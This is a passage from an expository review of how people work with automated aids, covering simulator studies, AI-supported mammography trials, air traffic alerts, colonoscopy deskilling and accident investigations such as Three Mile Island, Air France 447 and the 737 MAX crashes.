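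The objection about sample size is harder to answer. With eight crews each working under two conditions, the experiment reaches an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences among crews, which is a very large effect by the usual standards. "No effect observed" is thus compatible with a loss that a plant operator would care about. The small sample is not a reason to dismiss the rise in situation awareness, since the experiment did detect it, but how much the rise means depends on how situation awareness was measured.

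Neither side has shown what experienced crews do when a highly automated aid is wrong. The laboratory evidence gives some reason to expect trouble, particularly if the aid has been choosing the actions, but it isn't enough to predict how much.

### Displays that show the physical limits

*Ecological interface design* is meant to help operators deal with problems the designer did not foresee. Besides readings and alarms, the display shows the physical constraints that connect the readings, such as conservation of mass and energy. Operators can then check the plant and the automation against rules that still hold when equipment fails.

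If 12 litres of water flow into a tank every second and nine flow out, and the tank has a floor area of two square metres, the level should rise by nine centimetres a minute. But suppose the gauge shows a steady level and the aid reports that all is normal. On an ordinary display, the operator sees three numbers, each within its usual range, and no alarm. An ecological display might draw the two flows as bars joined by a line, which slopes when the flows are unequal, and show the actual trend in the level beside it. The operator could then see that the line slopes while the trend is flat, and would know without doing any arithmetic that either a sensor is wrong or water is leaving the tank by another route.

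The operator still has to find out which. But a leak nobody had thought of would produce the same contradiction as one with its own alarm, and that contradiction gives the operator a reason to doubt the aid's report. The same kind of evidence helped people reject wrong answers in the fact-checking experiments, and here it is always visible.

The display can mislead operators if a sensor is faulty. If the inflow meter wrongly read nine litres, the display would show a balanced tank and hide the leak. An aid using the same meter would also miss it. Adding a second meter to the inflow pipe would help more than displaying the first meter's reading differently. The method also needs a process with known constraints, such as the conservation of mass in a tank. No comparable law connects a shadow on a mammogram with a diagnosis.

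The evidence that ecological displays improve work with automation is much less developed than the theory. *Supporting System-Centered View of Operators Through Ecological Interface Design* (2003) presents two experiments, one of them in a flight simulator, and argues that such displays help operators act effectively in unexpected situations. It also describes the empirical support at the time as limited. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display changed the trade-off between routine work and failures, but it had too few experiments to rule out a benefit.

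### Displays that show what the automation is doing

An ecological display shows the process, while a transparency display shows the workings of the automation. A set of slides on NASA's website gives the following argument for transparency. Automation helps, but when it fails, people may respond badly because they have lost situation awareness. More automation increases both the benefits and this problem. Transparency supports awareness, so it should improve the response to failures without reducing the benefits, which the slides describe as a possible "free lunch".

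Several experiments have linked transparent displays to better awareness and smaller losses after a failure. This makes the nuclear experiment even harder to interpret, because a clear display of the automated procedure may have protected the crews from a loss they would have suffered with a worse display.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a better display improves awareness. If people lose awareness because they no longer work things out for themselves, as Endsley and Kiris suspect, showing them the automation's reasoning gives them more to read but leaves them just as passive. Bainbridge had a similar worry about displays so clear that they need no thought. In that case, letting operators choose some actions would do more good than explaining actions the machine has already chosen. If people instead lose awareness because information is missing or hard to find, a better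 display should be enough. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some operators a transparent display, some a share of the decisions, some both and some neither, and then having the automation fail.

A transparent display also takes attention to read. An operator who reads why the autopilot is turning has less time for the radio, and might have been better off with a short message. But a display that answers a question the operator already has may save time. Researchers have to measure how well operators do their other tasks while the automation is working, as well as how they respond when it fails, because ratings of the display's clarity would not settle whether it adds to workload or reduces it.

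The robot experiment by Dehais and colleagues illustrates how two benefits of transparency, helping people accept correct automation and helping them notice its mistakes, can be confused. Far more people let the robot return to base when the screen showed an explanation, and the robot was right to turn back. But a robot with a faulty battery gauge would have displayed the same message, and people might have accepted that too, as they accepted wrong answers that came with fluent explanations. To help an operator catch the error, the display would have to show information that doesn't come from the gauge, such as the battery's voltage or the distance the robot has covered since its last charge.

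### Small samples and expected failures

Simulator studies have trouble measuring the outcome that matters most, which is how often crews would mishandle a serious failure. If all eight crews in an experiment handled a failure correctly, the true share of crews that would mishandle it could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. With 32 crews, the limit would be about 9%. A regulator would want the true share to be far below either limit.

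Comparing two displays takes even more crews. Suppose a new display raises the share of crews who notice a wrong step by the automation from 60% to 80%, a major improvement. If each crew meets one such failure, the experiment needs about 80 crews per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few countries could spare that many reactor crews.

Researchers usually give each participant several failures, but only the first can come as a real surprise. In the driving studies, people responded about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and a car at 120 kilometres an hour travels 33 metres in that time. They were also about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Of the 129 studies, 92 had the same people drive under more than one condition, so the average response time of 2.72 seconds is probably too short for a driver whose car has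 never asked for help. The average also leaves out drivers who did not respond at all. Accidents depend on the slowest responses, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to predict crashes or to decide how much time to allow for a safe takeover.

But drivers may also respond more slowly in a simulator than on a road, because they know they can't be hurt, and only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Comparisons between two warnings in the same simulator are more trustworthy than the response times themselves, because both groups face the same artificial conditions. Even so, a warning that works better for drivers who expect a failure may not work better for those who don't.

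The nuclear crews met a valve fault in all four of their scenarios, so by the second they had good reason to look for one. That would reduce any harm from automation, since operators who expect trouble are less likely to become passive. Comparing only each crew's first scenario would avoid this problem, but with eight crews it would leave only two in each of the four conditions. Airlines and power companies already put their crews through regular simulator training, and adding a single unannounced automation error to those sessions could provide much larger samples. The crews would still know that something was likely to go wrong, because the training is meant to prepare them for faults.

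## Trials and observation of systems in use

Operators at work, unlike crews in a simulator, have no particular reason to expect a fault in the next case, and they handle far more cases than a laboratory could give them. But in studies of real work, the right answer may emerge only years later, if at all, and hospitals that buy a new system may differ in other ways from those that don't. Breast screening is the best-documented example, because registries record many of the cancers that radiologists miss and screening programmes have tried several ways of combining a radiologist's judgement with a computer's.

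### Computer marks on American mammograms

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection software for mammograms, after promising tests on selected images. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

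Early results from practice were poor. After seven American facilities adopted the software between 1998 and 2002, they recalled 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%, and did a fifth more biopsies. Their hit rate (sensitivity) rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, and their false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8%. These figures give a d′ of about 2.1 both before and after adoption, while the criterion c fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The marks apparently made radiologists readier to recall women but no better at telling who had cancer. The facilities could have lowered their threshold for recall without the software. Even the higher hit rate may be due to chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with the software came from women with cancer.

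Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison with digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. In total, 271 radiologists read 495,818 mammograms with the software and 129,807 without it. They detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and correctly cleared 91.6% of women without cancer with the software and 91.4% without it. Either way, they found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change the results, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

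Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both ways, the hit rate was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without. Readers in the eye-tracking experiments searched the unmarked parts of an image less thoroughly, which may explain the difference. Lehman and colleagues also cite a large study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible tumour abnormal if the software hadn't marked it. But they advise caution about their own result because it comes from a subgroup. These radiologists read only about 46,000 mammograms without the software, which at the study's average rate would include some 230 cancers. They also used the software at some sites and not at others, so differences between the sites may account for the lower hit rate.

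The marks were also rarely worth following. Even if the software helped radiologists find a fifth more cancers, which Lehman and colleagues call the most optimistic view, each extra cancer would come with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who gets used to dismissing marks is responding sensibly to those odds, as in the rare-event calculation, but will probably dismiss some true marks too.

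### A randomised trial in Sweden

In the Swedish trial MASAI, researchers randomly assigned women to mammography screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI program sent most examinations to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and it also marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women.

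The researchers then waited for *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. They needed these to calculate the hit rate, because screening results alone do not show how many cancers screening missed. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are hard to see, the hit rate was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

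Interval cancers matter more to patients than the hit rate, since they are the ones that screening failed to catch. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial's main purpose was to check that AI would not make them meaningfully more common, and it succeeded. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance. The published rates imply roughly these numbers of cancers:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
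|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All known cancers | 420 | 355 |

Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, yet doctors diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. Some of that difference may be chance. The rest probably reflects similar tumours that went unnoticed in the other group throughout the follow-up. Early detection may have spared some of the women a more advanced cancer, while others may have had a tumour that would never have harmed them. The extra diagnoses raise the hit rate in both cases. If the AI group had had 355 known cancers and the same 82 interval cancers, its hit rate would have been 76.9%, so the extra diagnoses account for a little over half of the improvement over 73.8%.

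The hit rate also depends on how long researchers follow the women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports hit rates of 43.7% for the first radiologist and 54.1% for Google's program in its retrospective part, which had 39 months of follow-up. Longer follow-up lowers the hit rate because it includes more cancers that were tiny or absent on the day of the mammogram. This makes hit rates from different screening studies hard to compare, but two groups in the same trial can still be compared fairly.

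MASAI's interim results showed a 44% lower reading workload and 29% more cancers detected, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Having one radiologist read each examination instead of two would have saved 50%, so a 44% saving means that roughly one examination in eight still had two readers, leaving aside consensus discussions.

The trial can't separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the marks. Fewer readings can't by themselves explain the extra cancers, because examinations in the AI group did not routinely have more readers than those in the other group. The marks may have helped radiologists find tumours they would have overlooked. But sorting could also have helped, if radiologists looked harder at images they knew to be high-risk, needed less evidence to recall those women, or had more time for each difficult case.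 A hospital that bought only the marks or only the sorting could not count on the same result. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare four groups, with sorting only, marks only, both and neither.

The marks that older software put on American mammograms brought no such benefit, but this doesn't prove that sorting produces the benefit, because the programs and the comparisons also differed. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes modern deep-learning programs as a different technology from the older software, whose success in experiments didn't carry over to clinics. American researchers compared one radiologist using marks with one working without them, while the Swedish trial compared readings with AI, usually by one radiologist, with readings by two radiologists without it.

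### An alert after the radiologist's verdict

The safety net in the German PRAIM study is a purer test of showing the machine's opinion after the human's. Of the 3,959 examinations in the AI group that scored above the alert threshold, 1,726 produced no alert, presumably because the radiologist using the program had already called the images suspicious. The alert appeared in about one in 117 of the group's examinations, and radiologists changed their verdict in 48% of those cases.

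When the veterinary radiologists committed to an answer before seeing the program's, they changed only 5% of the answers it disputed. One reason for the difference may be that the German alert appeared only for the most suspicious images, whereas the veterinary program gave an opinion on every finding. The German radiologists also had to accept or reject the alert explicitly, and accepting it was a small step because it only sent the images to the consensus conference. The conference turned down about half of the accepted alerts and recalled 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer.

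Cancer was diagnosed in 38% of the recalls that followed an accepted alert, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. There was one cancer for every 11 alerts. The older American software, even on the optimistic assumption, would have produced thousands of false marks for each extra cancer. The German program was probably more accurate, but its interface also removed every alert that would have repeated a conclusion radiologists had already reached. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with a safety-net alert, more than three times as long as on those with neither tag nor alert.

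Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be wrong for some of them, because two radiologists read every examination and the second may have spotted a tumour that the first missed. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, and screening with the program found 1.0 more cancers per 1,000 after statistical adjustment. The safety net could therefore account for most of the gain, but only if the second radiologist had also missed nearly all of these cancers.

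More than half of the overall gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer that hasn't spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. Its detection rate was 1.4 per 1,000 with the program and 0.8 without. Detection of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Lehman and colleagues also found more DCIS with the older software (1.2 per 1,000, compared with 0.9 without it), but no more invasive cancer. An interface that prompts radiologists to reconsider faint abnormalities may therefore add some diagnoses that don't benefit women. The study's planned follow-up may show whether this happened, which detection rates alone can't.

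Ng and colleagues tested an arrangement in which the AI program acted as a third reader and could refer an examination for further discussion. Eisemann and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers it helped find were aggressive. Showing the machine's opinion late therefore does not always turn up mainly harmless tumours. The alert threshold and the kind of abnormality the program recognises also affect which tumours are found.

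Eisemann and colleagues point out that the radiologists in PRAIM were still learning to use the program. If radiologists come to expect an alert whenever they miss something, they may read less carefully the first time. This would show up as a fall in the number of high-scoring examinations that they call suspicious before any alert appears, but not in the acceptance rate. The software already records the data needed to calculate this number.

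### Alerts to air traffic controllers

An alert that comes after a person's decision is much less useful if the software has no record of that decision. Air traffic controllers watch aircraft on radar and give pilots instructions by voice. Separate software calculates where the aircraft are heading and warns the controller if two may come too close (a conflict alert) or one is too near the ground (a low-altitude alert). If a controller has just told a pilot to turn, the software detects the turn only after the pilot has acted and the radar has picked up the change. Until then, it may warn about a problem the controller has already solved.

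The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a study of air traffic control safety alerts after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched 785 alerts with voice recordings. They counted as a response any communication that addressed the situation, such as an instruction to climb or a warning about nearby traffic.

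| Alert | Number | No response | Estimated nuisance alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, between airports | 231 | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict, near airports | 376 | 44% | 81% |
| Low altitude, between airports | 46 | 91% | 97% |
| Low altitude, near airports | 132 | 61% | 87% |

When controllers responded, they usually did so before the alert, in 67% of conflict situations and 68% of low-altitude ones. The last column combines the alerts that came after a response with those that got no response. Controllers responded after only about one in six conflict alerts, and the recordings can't show how many of those responses the alert prompted.

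Many alerts ended before anyone could have acted on them. A controller needs about 11 seconds to exchange messages with a pilot, and an aircraft coming in to land needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. But 31% of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports lasted no more than 12 seconds, and 36% of those for aircraft near airports lasted no more than 15. In these cases, either the controller had already acted or the danger passed without any action.

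Controllers also had information that the software lacked. About half of the aircraft in conflict alerts between airports had a special status, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace or training flights with manoeuvres agreed in advance. It was right to do nothing in these cases, but the controller still had to look at the alert to know that. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend a snooze button that would silence an alert until the situation met further criteria. This would let the controller give the software some of the missing information without losing the warning altogether.

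The logs don't show whether the unanswered alerts reflected dangerous inattention or sound judgement. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample, and none of the 480 low-altitude alerts, led to an official safety error, which suggests that controllers usually judged well. However, the true error rate for conflict alerts could still be as high as about 1 in 500 at 95% confidence. The study was also too small to include the rare case that had worried the FAA, in which a controller dismisses an alert that turns out to be real.

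A missing response can also mean that the controller is waiting. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, argue that signal detection theory doesn't fully describe this work, because controllers sometimes act before the alert and sometimes delay until they know more. A controller who sees two aircraft converging may wait another half-minute before changing either one's course. The theory's single yes or no leaves out that choice, as would a log that records only whether an operator responded. To tell a considered delay from an overlooked alert, a system would have to record when the controller looked at the alert or acknowledged it.

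### When the program disagrees and gives no reason

Logs record what operators did but seldom why. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports ten months of observing radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital, covering more than 1,000 diagnoses. In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the result of an AI tool. The tools disagreed with them in most of the observed cases and never gave reasons for their results. Published studies had found each tool about as accurate as radiologists, but only the radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly used the results in their final judgement.

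Those radiologists were searching CT scans, stacks of thin cross-sections of the chest, for small growths called nodules. A scan can contain hundreds of white spots that are normal tissue. When the tool circled a spot the radiologist had passed over, the radiologist could scroll through the neighbouring slices to see whether it continued as a blood vessel, change the contrast to judge its density, and compare it with an older scan. One radiologist checked three new marks this way, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks *AI interrogation practices*.

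The breast radiologists had a tool that marked areas on mammograms as malignant. They usually glanced at the marked tissue and dismissed the mark. One complained that the tool had marked some calcium deposits but not others that looked identical. These radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, so they had little time to investigate. They also found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to spot it, and a mark on tissue they had already examined didn't help with that decision.

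The third department estimated the maturity of children's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age. The tool gave its answer in years and months, and software entered it in the draft report. The radiologists didn't know how anyone could be so precise, or which bones the tool had used. When they disagreed with it, they could only look again at the same X-ray and the same textbook, and they rarely changed their minds. The tool could have mapped the areas that most influenced its estimate, but the hospital hadn't installed that feature.

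An unexplained answer was therefore still useful when it directed the radiologist to something they could examine independently. A radiologist can check a circled area on a CT scan against the surrounding slices, and the fact-checkers who opened a source could similarly check a claim for themselves. The bone-age tool might have allowed a comparable check if it had displayed the reference image closest to its estimate, with the deciding bones highlighted.

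This explanation fits the three departments, but they differed in too many ways for the comparison to prove it. The lung radiologists had richer images, but they also had a different tool and thought it made up for their own weaknesses. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that time pressure and how much the tool reduces uncertainty also matter. They had no data on long-term patient outcomes, so they couldn't tell whether the lung radiologists' extra work made their diagnoses more accurate. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore their tool, since earlier marks had done little good in American practice. Ignoring a tool quickly is reasonable if its disagreements are nearly always mistakes, but someone has to check periodically that this is still true.

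In all three departments, the tool added work, including on routine cases. A doctor normally asks a colleague for an opinion only when in doubt, but these tools produced one for every patient. A hospital that buys such a tool to save time may therefore pressure radiologists to skip the checks that make the tool's output useful.

### Unaided skill after the AI arrives

One lung radiologist in Lebovitz and colleagues' study had come to rely on the tool as a second look. When a technical fault kept its results from loading, she messaged and then telephoned a technician, worked on another patient while she waited, and reluctantly finished the diagnosis without it. She could still make the diagnosis alone, but long use of an aid might weaken a person's judgement, and combining it with a machine's is worthwhile only if it remains good.

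Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether endoscopists at four Polish centres became worse at finding adenomas without AI after they had begun using it. Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and endoscopists look for them with a camera. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that detects growths during the examination, and from then on they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

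HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports a 95% confidence interval for this fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from slight to severe. Adjusting for age and sex didn't weaken the result. The adjustment matters because adenomas are much more common in older people and in men, so a different mix of patients could produce such a fall. The unadjusted rates give an odds ratio of 0.73, meaning the odds of finding an adenoma were 27% lower after the introduction, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.69.

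Other changes over those months could still have caused the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The random assignment doesn't rule out other causes, because it applied only to colonoscopies after the AI arrived. A busier schedule or a change in who was referred for colonoscopy would affect the comparison between before and after. A stronger study would introduce the AI at different centres in a random order, so that researchers could compare endoscopists who had started using it with others who hadn't during the same months.

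Even if the AI was the cause, three months is a short time to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that exposure to AI may have affected how endoscopists behave. Someone used to waiting for the software to point out growths might move the camera faster or search less actively when the software is off, while still being able to find them. A lapse in attention might disappear after a reminder or a few days without AI, but a lost skill would need retraining. Measuring how quickly detection recovers after the AI is switched off would help distinguish the two.

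There is some evidence on the other side. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study "a reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with computer-aided detection. An aid that points out growths could teach endoscopists to recognise kinds they used to overlook, at least if they keep searching for themselves. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the effect may depend on the endoscopists' experience and how they use the software.

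A decline in unaided performance would also lead trials to overstate the aid's benefit. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using AI. A year later, the same endoscopists find them in 26% of patients with AI and 22% without. A randomised trial at that point would measure a gain of 4 percentage points from the AI, even though the endoscopists found adenomas in more patients before it was introduced. Trials in which the same doctors work both with and without an aid therefore need a record of how those doctors performed before they first used it.

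The loss also makes the pair less accurate. In the pump example, if the operator's d′ fell from 2 to 1.5, the pair's best possible d′ would fall from about 3.6 to 3.35. The damage would be greater on cases the aid gets wrong, where only the operator can supply the right answer, and on days when the aid isn't working. Regular sessions without the aid would give operators practice and show whether their own judgement is getting worse. But a hospital would be denying patients in those sessions help that it believes works. Radiologists could avoid this by practising on old images with known outcomes, but endoscopists would need recorded video or a simulator, neither of which fully tests how they move the camera.

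## Accident investigations

Trials and workplace studies rarely include a disaster, whereas accident investigators work backwards from one using recorders, logs and interviews. In each accident below, the system contained evidence that could have corrected the crew's mistake, but it either did not reach the person who needed it or arrived in a form that was easy to misread.

### A light that showed a command

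At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. Pressure in the circuit rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

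That October, the President's Commission on the accident reported that the control room's light for this valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed. They did not stop the leak until they shut a second valve in the same pipe, about two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began, according to BTW Media.

Other readings contradicted the light during that time. The valve's drain pipe was hotter than normal, pressure in the cooling circuit was falling, and water was collecting in the sump of the reactor building. But a small leak had kept the drain pipe hot for weeks, so the operators had a harmless explanation for its temperature. A gauge also suggested that the circuit was too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

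More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that at least 52 alarms were always lit, even on ordinary days. One more lit alarm was therefore weak evidence that anything was wrong. Operators also testified that a maintenance tag had covered one of the indicator lights for the emergency feedwater valves.

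A light that shows the command sent to a valve also matches the valve's position unless the valve fails, so operators have good reason to treat it as a position light. But it cannot reveal a stuck valve, which is when operators most need to know the position. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required plants to show the position of relief valves directly. Displaying the command as well lets software automatically flag a valve that has received the signal to close but still measures as open. It also gives operators a second reading to compare if the position sensor fails.

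### One track number, two aircraft

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the airliner was a fighter descending towards them.

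The first official account repeated this belief. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff described an aircraft diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside the civilian air corridor. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the airliner had been climbing inside the corridor. The ship's own combat system, Aegis, had recorded the climb.

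The captain, Will Rogers, could not easily see this for himself. The large screens he was probably watching did not show speed or altitude, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*. Those figures were on the radar operators' consoles, so he depended on someone reading them out. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone also had to compare two altitude readings from that same aircraft.

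Aegis identified each aircraft by a track number. When two ships were following the same aircraft under different numbers, the system matched them and kept one. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that Flight 655 was track 4474 on the Vincennes until the system matched it to track 4131 from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, kept 4131, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. A system that had kept the old number out of use for a few minutes, or flagged that it now belonged to another aircraft, would have prevented this particular mistake.

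The captain of the Sides correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. His radar showed a steady climb, and he had detected none of the electronic emissions of an F-14 fighter. He didn't pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, had better information. No display or procedure alerted Rogers that the captain of the Sides disagreed with the Vincennes crew's identification.

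The reused track number explains the answer Rogers received, but it may not explain every report of a descent. Press accounts of the investigation put more weight on operators misreading correct data under combat stress. A better altitude display would help with such misreadings in a way that better handling of track numbers would not. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the devices that displayed critical information on approaching targets, along with psychological testing of Aegis operators.

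### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

Air France 447, the Rio de Janeiro to Paris flight that illustrated the out-of-the-loop problem, also had a warning that behaved misleadingly. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measured the aircraft's airspeed while the captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls. The flight computers detected inconsistent airspeeds, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. An aircraft stalls, or loses lift, when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep.

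The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The table lists the main events as France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed them.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 02:11:45 | Just after the captain returns, the measured speeds become invalid and the warning stops |
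| About 02:12:15 | The pilot lowers the nose, the speeds become valid and the warning restarts |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

The warning stopped because the computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. Airliners don't normally fly that slowly, so a reading below 60 knots usually means that the aircraft is on the ground or a sensor has failed. But the aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speed fell below 60 knots. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it brought the measured speed back above 60 knots and set off the warning again. A pilot guided by the sound alone would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

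Nobody knows whether the pilot reasoned this way. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never referred to the warning, which at one point sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and that the cockpit had no direct display of the angle of attack. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crew either thought the warnings were false or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign that it was flying too fast.

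The original sensor fault made the speed on the left-hand display invalid for only 29 seconds, and the left-hand and standby displays disagreed for slightly less than a minute. Most of the stall came later, when the pilots had to decide which instruments to trust again. In its *Final Report* (2012), the BEA lists the lack of a clear display of the airspeed inconsistencies among the reasons the crew did not identify the problem. The computers disconnected the autopilot in response to the disagreement, but the pilots had to work out why themselves. The three sets of probes did not help, because a computer can reject one faulty probe but not several that ice has blocked at the same time.

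Air France had begun fitting new probes two days before the crash. Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that the BEA also asked for a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds. On the pilots' forum PPRuNe, Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012) discussed a European certification rule that already required a stall warning, once started, to continue until the angle of attack returned to about the level that set it off.

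### Two sensors, one in control

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors and software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too high. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, the aircraft's two flight computers took turns controlling its pitch, and each used only the sensor on its own side. Each computer could have read the other sensor, but the design did not let it use that reading.

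On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The crew saw different speeds and altitudes on the two sides of the cockpit, and the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall. A program called MCAS, acting on the faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manuals, so they had no way to know what it was doing. The plane crashed less than 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

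The aircraft should have displayed the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the sensors gave different angles. Boeing intended this alert to be standard, but the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which most did not have. World of Aviation reports that the Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing factor. Boeing maintained that pilots did not need the alert to fly the aircraft, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

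Both positions are partly right. The alert would not have identified the faulty sensor or revealed that MCAS was using it. The Lion Air crew already knew the instruments on their two sides disagreed. A more useful message would have linked the disagreement to its consequence, for example by stating that automatic nose-down trim was using the left sensor and that the right one disagreed.

The alert might have done more good the day before, when another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. That crew reported the differences in speed and altitude, and mechanics worked on those symptoms. The investigators noted that without the alert, the crew could not document the miscalibrated sensor. An interface can therefore leave mechanics, as well as operators, without information they need.

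A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people. By then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, but knowing what the automation was doing did not give the crew enough control over it. They switched off the electric trim but could not move the trim wheel by hand at the speed they were flying. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

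Boeing says the redesigned MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to an erroneous reading, and never pushes harder than the pilot can counter with the control column. The disagreement alert now works on every aircraft. With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which sensor is right, so it now leaves the decision to the pilots. That is reasonable because they can fly the aircraft without MCAS, but it would be a poor choice for automation that the crew cannot do without.

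### A routine alert and a low altimeter

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), found problems with the control tower's conflict alert and the helicopter's altitude readings.

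The conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision. It consisted of a tone, a flashing "CA" beside each aircraft on the radar display, and an entry in a list. Three algorithms could trigger it, some using the aircraft's predicted paths and others their current positions, but the alert was the same whichever one did, so the controller had to work out how serious it was. In the half-hour before the accident, the tone was audible behind 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. The NTSB cites Allendoerfer and colleagues' finding that most such alerts are nuisances, and concludes that alerts graded by severity would probably speed up responses to the most critical ones.

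The controller did respond to this alert, though. Six seconds after it began, he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds as he spoke, which blocked most of that instruction. The instructor pilot replied that he had the aircraft in sight, but the NTSB thinks he was probably looking at another one in the line approaching the main runway. Only 5% to 7% of northbound arrivals used the runway the jet was heading for.

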